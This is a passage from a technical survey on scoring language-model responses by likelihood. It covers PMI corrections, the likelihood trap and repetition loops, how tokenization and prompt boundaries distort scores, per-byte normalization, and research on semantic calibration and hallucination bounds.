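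In practice, estimating P(y) requires a substitute for the missing question. Holtzman and colleagues used a short piece of the prompt, such as "because", since their estimates with no context varied wildly. The testing program that Biderman and colleagues maintain offers PMI as an option, with an empty string, a start-of-text marker or a word such as "Answer:" as the substitute. They describe the method as nonstandard.

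Holtzman and colleagues compared PMI with raw and mean log-probability on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions. PMI came first or tied for first on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. It raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of common-sense questions. They also suggest the mean may work partly as a crude form of PMI. Tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens in an answer is a rough guide to how improbable the answer is without a question.

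PMI did worse where the probability it subtracts was useful. On an easier set of science questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 73.5% with raw likelihood and 63.3% with PMI. Many of the right answers there were stock phrases, so being common was evidence in their favor. In another test, the model has to pick the best continuation of a passage, and the wrong options tend to fit the topic but read strangely. PMI scored 53.5%, raw likelihood 57.6% and the mean 77.2%. A strange sentence is improbable with or without the passage, so subtracting one log-probability from the other removes the evidence that something is wrong with it.

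PMI can also be misleadingly high for very rare strings. If the question raises the probability of an answer from one in a billion to one in 100,000, its PMI is 9.2, well above the 5.3 of "heart attack", although the model would almost never give that answer. A response that repeats unusual words from the question could get a higher PMI this way whether or not it is right.

Correcting for common words does not solve the problem of common messages either. One of the five scores that Hu and colleagues tested subtracts the log of each token's overall frequency from its log-probability and averages the results, which they show is the average pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each token and the text before it. This score and the mean were the two best at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but the PMI score still fell within the 75% limit. To bring generator scores closer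 to the model's verdicts, Rodriguez and colleagues prefer to subtract a response's log-probability under a prompt that asks for a wrong answer, and use PMI as a substitute that takes less compute.

### The likelihood trap

Very unlikely text is often gibberish, so likelihood gives some indication of fluency. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate the quality of 100 GPT-2 continuations that covered a wide range of likelihoods. Average ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 nats and then fell, a decline Zhang and colleagues called the likelihood trap.

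The continuations were all about 30 tokens long, so length does not explain this. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a sensible continuation about the team's players had a log-probability of −74, while one that soon began to copy the prompt word for word had −14. Texts above the turning point made up less than 0.5% of the model's free samples. The trap therefore matters mainly to someone who searches for the most likely response, or who scores text that the model would seldom write.

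GPT-2 often repeated itself when a program selected for high-probability text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), 73.66% of passages ended in a repeating phrase when the program always took the most probable next token. The figure was 28.94% with beam search and 0.28% for human text. Each time a phrase recurred, the model gave it a higher probability of recurring again. The beam-search passages had a geometric mean token probability of about 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the human text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing regularly includes words that are hard to predict.

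Even a perfect model's most probable text would be unusual. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. But all heads comes up only about once in 38,000 sets of 100 tosses, while exactly ten tails comes up about 13% of the time because some 17 trillion sequences have ten tails. Likewise, a text made up entirely of the most predictable words is unlike nearly everything people write, even though no other text is more probable.

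Training on human preferences adds another reason for likelihood and quality to diverge. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the formula for the optimum of reward training, which in logarithms reads

log π*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

For a given prompt, the average of the left side is almost the same from one large sample of the trained model's responses to another, and so is log Z(x). So if one sample has a higher average reward than another, its average log-probability under the reference model must be lower. This holds for averages over large samples and doesn't determine which of two individual responses is better.

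### Whether current models still do this

Repetition has become rarer in ordinary chat models but has returned in some reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight models problems from a high-school math contest and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks each token (a word or word piece). At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from the model's own probabilities. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

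At low temperature, 76% of responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped, compared with 37% from a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. Another 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, looped only 4% of the time, but a small model trained on its outputs looped 30% of the time. Looping fell as the temperature rose, and several instruction-tuned models without long reasoning looped little at any temperature.

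One of the causes that Pipis and colleagues propose resembles the competition between wordings. They trained small models to find a path through a simple network. At a junction with five branches, the path in the training examples followed the correct branch 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell the branches apart does best in training by giving each a probability of 14%. Going back is then the single most probable move, even though the examples favored going forward, and a program that always takes the most probable move will keep going back. In a real solution, the easy move might be to restate a known fact, while the model splits the remaining probability between the useful next step and many others that it rates as equally plausible.

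Developers advise users not to aim for the most likely output. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that they usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to prevent loops.

Human writing also remains less predictable than what models produce. In *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B to rank the possible next tokens at about 100,000 points in encyclopedia text. The human writers chose tokens ranked third or lower more often than standard sampling methods do. Ding and colleagues also cite a study of five open-weight models in which 8% to 18% of the tokens people chose fell outside the limits that common sampling methods impose. These comparisons show that human text is not the most likely text, but they don't show that readers would rate the likelier text lower.

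Shi and colleagues come closer to testing quality. They classified answers to math and common-sense questions as correct if their log-probability was above a threshold, then compared these labels with a large language model's judgments. Classification accuracy improved quickly as they raised the threshold to −2.5, leveled off between −2.5 and −1.0, and then fell. They conclude that it is better to use likelihood to filter out bad answers than to maximize it. But a very strict threshold also rejects many correct answers, so the final drop doesn't necessarily mean that the most likely answers are worse.

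None of these studies repeats the 2020 experiment by asking people to rate a current model's text across the full range of likelihoods. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) instead compares likelihood with correctness, and finds that the strength and direction of the relationship vary between datasets. For base models, the relationship is often negative on a test of following instructions.

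## How tokenization enters the score

A response with fixed wording has more than one possible score, because a model's vocabulary usually allows many ways to split the same characters into tokens. In the Australian example, the tokenizer split "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra". The vocabulary may also contain "Canb" and "erra", and it almost certainly contains the single letters. The model gives each split its own probability, but the usual likelihood score counts only the tokenizer's standard split.

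### One string, many splits

Most current models tokenize text with byte-pair encoding. The tokenizer starts from single bytes or characters and joins neighboring pieces according to a fixed, ordered list of merges, which its developers derived from how often pieces occur together in a large collection of text. The same text therefore always gets the same standard split. The vocabulary also allows other splits, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2's vocabulary allows 52 ways to split the word "Tokens" and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split the paper's abstract.

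The probability that the model produces the string y, however it cuts it up, is the sum over all of them:

P(y | x) = Σ P(t | x),

where t runs over every token sequence that spells y. Researchers call this marginalizing over tokenizations. Suppose "Canberra" had only two splits. The standard one has a probability of 0.63, as before. If the model gives "Canb" a probability of 0.002 as the first token and "erra" a probability of 0.5 after it, the other split has a probability of 0.001. The full probability is 0.631, and the log-probability rises from −0.462 to −0.460 nats.

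If the standard split holds a share s of the string's full probability, the usual score equals log P(y | x) + log s, so it is too low by −log s. In the example, s is 0.998 and the error is negligible, but s can be much smaller. Geh and colleagues found that under the model Gemma, the standard split of "tongueless" held a share of 0.474, less than the 0.518 for "tongue" plus "less", which makes the usual score about 0.75 nats too low. For "Hypnopaturist", the standard split held a share of 0.0004, an error of 7.8 nats.

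Such cases are rare because models learn from data that contain each string only in its standard split. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) explains that a perfect model would therefore give every other split a probability of zero. Real models give every token in the vocabulary at least a tiny probability, so nonstandard splits get some too.

A nonstandard split presents the same text in an unfamiliar format, so its low probability is not evidence against the model's endorsement of the text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models still do well on English tasks when they receive the prompt in nonstandard splits. A model can therefore correctly interpret a token sequence that it would almost never generate.

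### How much the usual score leaves out

Geh and colleagues proved that computing the full sum is #P-hard, which makes it impractical for long strings. Researchers instead estimate the sum by drawing splits at random from a distribution that favors plausible ones, dividing each split's probability under the model by its chance of being drawn, and averaging the results.

Cao and Rimell (2021) argued in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* that the single-split score understates a model's ability, especially on unfamiliar text. They trained English and German models on news and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. Counting more splits barely changed perplexity on similar news articles, but lowered it by up to 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers and 0.9% on German web pages. The 1.9% reduction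 is about 0.019 nats per word, less than 0.4% of the log-probability.

Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, ran a similar test on GPT-2 and on BLOOM, a multilingual model. The table gives some of their results, and its last column converts the gap into the factor by which the usual score would underrate a typical 100-character passage.

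| Text | Model | Gap, as a share of log-probability | Factor per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, English | GPT-2 | 0.45% | 1.4 |
| Tweets | GPT-2 | 1.56% | 8.4 |
| Speech transcripts | GPT-2 | 1.99% | 4.1 |
| French | BLOOM | 0.10% | 1.1 |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.31% | 3.1 |
| Urdu | BLOOM | 1.00% | 1.8 |
| Python code | BLOOM | 0.56% | 1.2 |
| C++ code | BLOOM | 0.98% | 1.5 |

A few words account for most of the gap. Chirkova and colleagues divided the Wikipedia text into pieces of roughly one word. The standard split had more than 99.9% of the probability for 90% of the pieces and less than half for 0.7%, including "temnospondyls", "brevirostrine" and the name "Pugong".

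Geh and colleagues also compared the standard split with the estimated sum for answers to science questions, and never found the sum meaningfully higher. However, nonstandard splits could help a model choose answers. With a small, tuned number of samples, Llama 2's accuracy on one test rose from 30.8% to 33.1%, and eight of nine comparisons improved. The gain appeared before the estimate had stabilized, so it came from giving nonstandard splits more weight than the model gives them. Each test used about 1,000 questions, so some of the smaller gains could be chance.

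Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, took the opposite approach and removed the probability assigned to nonstandard splits. Across GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, this improved the score by 0.8 to 2.0 bits per string (a bit is 0.69 nats), or about 1% at most. The correction divides every string's probability by the same constant, so it can't change which of two responses ranks higher. For Llama-3.1-8B the constant is about 0.38, so only about 38% of the texts the model writes from scratch keep to the standard split throughout. That is compatible with the small gaps above, because a long text has many places where a single deviation can occur. Geh and colleagues had also noticed that longer texts are less likely to keep to the standard split, and they found most of the deviations in code and in languages other than English.

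The one large estimate comes from Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*. Their method follows several promising splits at once and adds up their probabilities. For Llama-3.2-1B, it lowered the bits per byte on a Wikipedia sample from 0.76 to 0.64, or about 16%, and three other models showed similar drops. The sample was only 4,000 bytes long and the result is far from the earlier estimates, so it needs to be repeated on more text before it can overturn them.

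For ordinary English prose, the distortion from omitting the other splits is small, well below the several nats that a change of length or wording can make. It can be large for a short answer that consists of a rare name or technical term, because the whole score then comes from one unusual word. It is also larger for informal text, some code and languages that were scarce in the training data. None of these studies measured numbers separately, so the size of the distortion for them is an open question. The PMI correction may remove part of the distortion. If the standard split has the same share s with and without the question, log s cancels in the subtraction.

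Tokenizers split some languages into more tokens per word than others, and this affects more than the summed log-probability. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models prompts in 27 languages, tokenized with random nonstandard splits. Average accuracy fell by 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B, relative to the standard split. Accuracy fell more in languages with more tokens per word, so robustness in English does not carry over to them. These figures measure task accuracy, not likelihood.

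Qwen's tokenizer splits text in Tamil, Telugu, Bengali and several other languages almost into single characters. A score based on one split therefore omits few alternative splits, but each response has many more tokens, which affects any score divided by the token count.

### When the prompt ends in the wrong place

A much larger error can arise where the prompt meets the response. Tokenizers usually attach the space between two words to the second word, so " one" and "one" are different tokens. Vieira and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the" and found that " one" had a probability of 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, a drop of 14.5 nats in log probability. The combined text was the same both times, but the added space had become a separate token, which the tokenizer's standard split would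 not place before "one".

A prompt that stops inside a word causes the same problem. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo2-1B gave " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello", but gave "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 after "Hello wor". The second prompt contains more of the answer, yet the rest of the answer gets a probability about 60 times lower. The problem can also affect numbers, because some tokenizers group digits from the right. With groups of three, "1234" is split into "1" and "234", but adding a 5 to the end changes the split to "12" and "345".

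To measure the average effect on prediction, Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random characters and had OLMo2-1B predict the next character. The loss was 6.94 bits per character with the usual method and 0.87 with a method that handles the boundary correctly. On Chinese text, the second method reduced Qwen3-1.7B-Base's loss from 5.47 to 3.43. Chinese has no spaces between words and a token can span several words, so a prompt may end partway through a token even if it ends with a complete word.

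A common repair, token healing, deletes the last token of the prompt and requires the model's next token to begin with the deleted characters. This fixes the proverb, but it can fail when the damage goes back further. GPT-2's tokenizer ends the prompt "Hello, worl" with the tokens " wor" and "l". After deleting "l", the model's most probable choice is to put "l" back, and it goes on to write "worlwide". The general solution works with characters:

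P(response | prompt) = P(text begins with prompt + response) / P(text begins with prompt).

Each probability on the right is a sum over the token sequences that cover the given characters, and the last token may run past their end. Hayase and colleagues include only standard splits in this sum. Away from the end of the prompt there is just one such split, so the correction requires less than one extra token of computation on average. Their method closely matches the original model's performance on whole tokens (0.87 bits per character against 0.85). Because the method leaves out nonstandard splits, this agreement is not evidence about how much probability those splits hold.

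A scorer who already has the response can usually avoid the problem by moving a trailing space from the prompt to the start of the response. Chat formats also help, because a special marker between the user's message and the reply forces a token boundary there. The problem returns if the scorer supplies the opening words of the reply and leaves a space after them.

Spaces also complicate the score of a single word inside a response. Since the space after a word belongs to the next token, the word's tokens don't show whether the word ends there. Some researchers who use likelihood to predict reading times therefore add the following space to each word's score. In *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024) argue that this isn't the only correct choice. They recommend converting the model's predictions from tokens to characters,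 which lets an experimenter score any stretch of text, with or without the spaces around it.

### Why evaluators divide by bytes

A mean log-probability depends on how many tokens the tokenizer produces, so means from models with different tokenizers are in different units. Suppose two models each give the same 60-byte answer a log-probability of −12 nats. If one tokenizer cuts the answer into 12 tokens and the other into 20, the means are −1.0 and −0.6. The second model looks more confident, although both find the answer equally probable. Dividing by bytes gives −0.2 for both. Evaluators often report the result as bits per byte:

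bits per byte = −ln P / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Cao and Rimell divided by the number of words for the same reason, and Chirkova and colleagues divided by the number of characters. Any of these units works when every model scores the same text, because the denominator is then the same for every model.

When two texts are in different languages, the gap between their scores depends on whether it is measured per token, per character or per byte. In tests by Hayase and colleagues, OLMo2-1B had an average loss (the log-probability with its sign flipped) of 2.67 nats per token on English, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base had 3.43 on Chinese. An English token covered about 4.5 characters and a Chinese one about 1.4, so the losses per character were 0.85 and 3.50 bits. The Chinese loss is therefore 1.3 times the English one per token but 4.1 times per character. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes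 and an English letter one, so the ratio per byte is about 1.4. None of these ratios shows that one model is more confident in what its text says, because a Chinese character carries more information than an English letter, and the models and texts also differ.

Within a single model, dividing by bytes is another form of length normalization and has the weaknesses described earlier. It does prevent a response from gaining or losing just because the tokenizer splits its script into many tokens. A reported score is hard to interpret without its unit. Biderman and colleagues note that the report on the first Llama models documented its normalization for each task and gave more such information than most reports.

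## What the probabilities estimate and when they are calibrated

Even without distortion from length, wording and tokenization, a response's likelihood is the probability that the model generates it, which can differ from the probability that it is true. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that much of the research on model confidence treats these probabilities as the same.

### One coin, three probabilities

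Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that has learned to imitate text should give "heads" a probability that matches how often people write it at that point in a text about the coin. That could be 80% if people mention heads more readily than tails. Wagner and Abend also cite tests in which models favored heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair.

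If the task is to predict the toss, always answering "heads" is right 70% of the time, while answering "heads" in 70% of cases and "tails" in 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The ideal answerer therefore gives "heads" a probability of 100%. Both this figure and the imitator's 80% differ from the coin's 70% chance of landing heads.

Wagner and Abend call the imitator's task "distribution estimation" and the answerer's task "response prediction". Next-token prediction trains an imitator. Reward training moves the model toward being an answerer. The reward function scores one response at a time, so the average reward is highest when the model always gives the best response. The penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps it from always giving that response.

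A prompt can have a similar effect without further training, because some of the text a base model imitates consists of predictions. Suppose half the people who predict the toss always say "heads", and the other half say it 70% of the time. "Heads" then makes up 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85% of the predictions, and a perfect imitator would give it a probability of 0.85. For the imitator's probability to equal the coin's 70%, the predictors would have to know the true odds and guess at random in proportion to them, but someone who wants to be right has no reason to guess that way.

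Reports of observed tosses come closer, since complete and honest reports would contain "heads" 70% of the time. But people often leave out what they find obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a study in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

The same reasoning applies to questions of fact. Wagner and Abend imagine two models that give the same date when asked about an economist's birthday, but one adds that it isn't sure. If no other date is more likely to be right, both models should give that date every time. The difference in confidence then appears in the wording, and a model can give the date with probability near 1 while being very unsure that it's right.

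Wagner and Abend therefore propose that models state probabilities as part of their answers, which they call second-order prediction. For the coin, "70%" is the most accurate answer, so training for accuracy no longer distorts the probability. They concede that the probabilities models state today are often poorly calibrated, and that listing every option with its probability is impractical for long outputs such as stories. They think better models can overcome the calibration problem, whereas removing a bias toward "heads" from the token probabilities would require different training data or a different training objective.

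This argument concerns ideal models. Real models also spread their probability because they have learned only part of what the text contains. If every answer in a trivia book is right, a perfect imitator of the book would give each one a probability of 1. A weaker imitator spreads its probability over several answers, and next-token training penalizes it for spreading too much or too little. Its probabilities could therefore match its success rate even though nothing in its training refers to truth. To test this, researchers need to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer.

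### Counting meanings instead of strings

Early tests, such as those in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), avoided the problem by using multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole response. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) reports that such studies found that base models' letter probabilities are often calibrated, that calibration can improve with model size, and that training on human feedback often harms it.

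For open-ended questions, researchers began to sample several responses and group them by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) popularized a measure based on this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Two responses belong to the same group if each implies the other. If πₖ is the share of responses in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ πₖ ln πₖ.

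Semantic entropy is zero when all the responses have the same meaning and rises as their meanings vary more. Nakkiran and colleagues use a simpler measure, semantic confidence, which is the share of responses in the largest group with the same meaning.

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital 50 times. It answers just "Canberra" 32 times, names Canberra in a longer sentence 6 times, and answers "Sydney" 10 times and "Melbourne" twice. Grouping the answers by city gives shares of 76%, 20% and 4%, so the semantic confidence is 76%. The semantic entropy is 0.66 nats, compared with 1.10 if the three cities had come up equally often. With only 50 samples, chance can easily move the 76% by 6 percentage points in either direction. Sampling also works for models whose developers withhold log-probabilities, if users can sample from the unmodified distribution.

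Entropy takes all the groups into account, so it is useful for ranking questions by how uncertain the model is. But it isn't a probability, so unlike semantic confidence, it can't be compared directly with a success rate. A model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions on which its semantic confidence is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

A single wording of an answer can have a far lower probability than the answer itself. The long sentence about Canberra as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne had a log-probability of about −8, while the answer it gives had a probability of 76%, or a log-probability of −0.27.

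Grouping responses requires deciding where a reply such as "probably heads" belongs, a question Wagner and Abend raise. When a long response contains several claims, it also requires choosing which claim to group by. Grouping by city would put the sentence about Canberra in the right group even if it gave the wrong founding date, so high semantic confidence applies only to the claim that defines the groups.

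### Why predicting text could produce calibration

To explain how calibration could arise without being a goal of training, Nakkiran and colleagues start from what would happen if a base model were miscalibrated. Suppose that on questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the training loss that depends on the choice between this answer and the rest is

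−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696 nats per question.

Lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. The model could do this by multiplying the probability of every response in the largest group by the same factor, here exp(−0.44), and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. The relative probabilities of the wordings within each group would stay the same, so the change would not increase any other part of the loss.

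Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. The adjustment may vary in size and direction with the model's confidence, but it must treat all responses in the largest group alike. The proof holds for any way of grouping responses.

Training a base model probably doesn't find the best possible parameters, but we assume it finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theoretical work on neural networks supports a weaker version of this assumption.

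The remaining question is whether the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Canberra" less likely as an answer, it has to change its probabilities for the first token, before it has given any answer. If that token is "Can", the answer will almost certainly be "Canberra", but a response that starts with "It" could still give a different answer. The model therefore needs to estimate, at each token, how likely it is to end up with its most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with these estimates needs only a small additional computation to produce the adjusted token probabilities. This shows that a model could represent the adjustment, but not that it would learn to do so in training.

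The probabilities estimate which answers the model itself will give, whether or not those answers are correct. A base model should therefore be calibrated when it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed. This is plausible for a question about the capital of Australia, but less plausible for a math problem that takes a page of working.

### Which models are calibrated

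Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters from several open-weight families, including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. They used four datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains math problems mostly at competition level. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions that were hard for OpenAI's earlier models.

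Each prompt included five examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning (chain of thought). The researchers used chain of thought only for math. They drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1. A program extracted the final answer from short and chain-of-thought responses to math problems. For most other responses, a language model extracted the answers and grouped those that agreed. The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations, using up to 10,000 questions from each dataset.

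They measured calibration error with a smoothed average of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The table shows the pattern for the six combinations of model type and response style.

| Model | Response style | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | word or phrase | yes | nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | sentence | yes | nearly always well calibrated |
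| Base | reasoning | no | underconfident on math |
| Instruction-tuned | word or phrase | no | often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | sentence | no | often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | reasoning | no | underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy among base models that answered directly. A small model can therefore answer most questions wrong and still have a semantic confidence that matches its success rate. In the multiple-choice results, by contrast, larger models were often better calibrated.

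These results contradict a broad reading of Wagner and Abend's argument. Wagner and Abend say that when a question follows worked examples, the model's probabilities should match those of a person answering it, which concentrate on the best guess. They also say that earlier studies generally found poor calibration. The base models in these tests received prompts of this kind and did not become overconfident, probably because all five examples had correct answers. Such a text resembles the imaginary trivia book more than a record of people's guesses, so the faithful-reporting condition roughly holds, and the remaining uncertainty is the model's own about the next answer.

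The results for instruction-tuned models fit Wagner and Abend's account much better, and one comparison suggests that preference training is a cause of the miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one further trained to imitate good responses, and one that had then gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Preference optimization worsened calibration much more than imitation training did, and left the third version clearly miscalibrated. This comparison covers only one family of models, but OpenAI's data show a similar change in GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so after it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint those data in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

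The formula for the optimum of reward training shows how this could happen. Suppose a model cannot tell a set of questions apart and gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, matching how often each is right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favor of the first answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. This raises its probability to 92%, but the answer is still right only 60% of the time. The model is no longer calibrated on these questions, even though the reward was accurate.

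Semantic calibration in base models applies only to the most common answer. It doesn't guarantee that an answer with a 20% share is right 20% of the time, so it may not hold for a response that someone else supplies. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that their mechanism can't produce calibration for every answer at once. Calibration also depends on the questions resembling the training text. The researchers expect it could fail on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, where the popular answer is often wrong.

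### When the model reasons first

Base models that were calibrated on math when they answered immediately became miscalibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain the miscalibration. On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right, but it made up well below 100% of the sampled answers. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes, the semantic confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer to such questions is almost certain to be right.

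Wagner and Abend describe the same effect among human judges. When many people answer independently and their mistakes are random, the chance that the majority is right is higher than its share of the votes. Agreement among samples then underestimates the chance that the most common answer is correct.

To test the explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues gave five Qwen2.5 base models a small trainable add-on and trained it to predict each model's eventual answers from the question alone. Testing each response style on GSM8K gave 15 cases. Calibration error was low where the add-on closely matched the model's distribution of answers. The match was poor and the error high in the reasoning cases and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The test doesn't require correct answers, so it could be used to detect miscalibration on questions whose answers aren't known.

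Reasoning also widens the gap between the likelihood of one response and the probability of its answer, which is an average over all the working z that the model might write before the final answer a:

P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(a | x, z).

Suppose one solution to a math problem has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.105, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.9. The probability of that exact solution is about 2 in 100 trillion. The probability of its final answer given the preceding working may be 0.99, because the working leads to that answer. If 60% of all attempts end with that answer, its probability given only the problem, P(a | x), is 0.6.

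Each figure is a correct probability, but of something different. The 0.99 reflects how well the answer follows from this working, and it could be just as high if the working contained a mistake. Only the 0.6 covers the other workings the model could have produced, and a user would need many samples to estimate it.

### Stated probabilities against summed ones

Wagner and Abend's proposal implies that a probability the model states in words should be a better guide than one calculated from its tokens. They cite earlier work that found this for models trained on human feedback. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, reports the opposite in a small study. A model read 200 short summaries of US financial data and classified the outlook for stocks into one of four categories, including "unsure". Dixon compared the probabilities the model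 assigned to the phrases for each category with the percentages it stated when asked. The top category matched the reference answer 88.5% of the time using the phrase probabilities and 81.5% using the stated percentages. The phrase probabilities also did better on two scores that penalize misplaced confidence.

Another of Dixon's experiments supports Wagner and Abend's doubts about raw probabilities. Dixon tested two small OpenAI chat models on invented cases whose exact odds could be calculated. The spread of a model's probability over the candidate answers had almost no correlation with the true uncertainty of the case. After Dixon fitted a correction on 240 cases with known odds, the correlation on new cases was 0.74. The raw probabilities therefore contained information about uncertainty, but not in a form that could be read directly.

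The layout of the prompt also mattered. Paraphrasing left the corrected estimates nearly unchanged in 94% of trials for one model and 100% for the other. Putting the evidence before the category definitions, without changing the content, reduced these figures to 71% and 81%. The study is too small to settle which kind of probability is better in general, but it shows that this can depend on the task and on whether the probabilities were calibrated against known cases.

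### A likelihood threshold as a test of validity

Kalai and colleagues use a base model as a classifier that accepts a response as correct if its probability is above a fixed threshold. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text depends on how well this classifier performs.

For each prompt c, they divide a finite set of plausible responses into valid ones, V_c, and errors, E_c. The judge accepts response r if the model's probability p̂(r | c) is greater than 1/min|E_c|, where min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. Half of the judge's test cases come from the training distribution p. The other half pair a random prompt with an error drawn uniformly from E_c. If err_iiv is the share of cases that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err is the probability that the model writes an error, then

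err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ.

Here max|V_c| is the largest number of valid responses for any prompt. The last term is δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of all prompt–response pairs above the threshold. It measures the difference between how often such pairs occur in the model's output and in the training distribution. The theorem assumes that the training distribution contains no errors and that the model's prompts come from the same distribution. It holds for base models of any architecture.

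The proof for a single prompt starts from the fact that twice the judge's error rate equals the share of training responses at or below the threshold plus the share of possible errors above it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so their share of all possible errors is at most the total probability the model gives them. The share of training responses at or below the threshold is within δ of the total probability the model gives to errors and valid responses there. The valid ones have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|. Adding these up gives 2 × err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the theorem.

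For example, a person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information might give every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge then rejects every date, so it is wrong about all the valid cases and its error rate is 50%. Since no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. The theorem then gives the model an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly its true rate of 364/365.

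Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues expect semantic calibration. If δ were large, the model could lower its loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. But a small δ is a weak form of calibration, because it concerns only one threshold, and even the uninformed model in the example has a δ of zero.

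A model can escape the bound by making δ large. One that answers "I don't know" to every question about a birthday makes no errors, but its output looks nothing like training text full of dates. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that such errors are inevitable only for base models. An earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that calibrated models must sometimes invent facts that they cannot work out from their training data. Wagner and Abend criticized that paper for assuming that a model's probabilities of generating answers ought to be calibrated, and limiting the claim to base models brings Kalai and colleagues close to their view.

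The newer paper extends that result to prompts. For facts with no pattern to learn, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. The exact bound is lower because it subtracts δ, a small term for the number of possible errors, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the last term is about 0.12, so the guaranteed minimum is closer to 8%.

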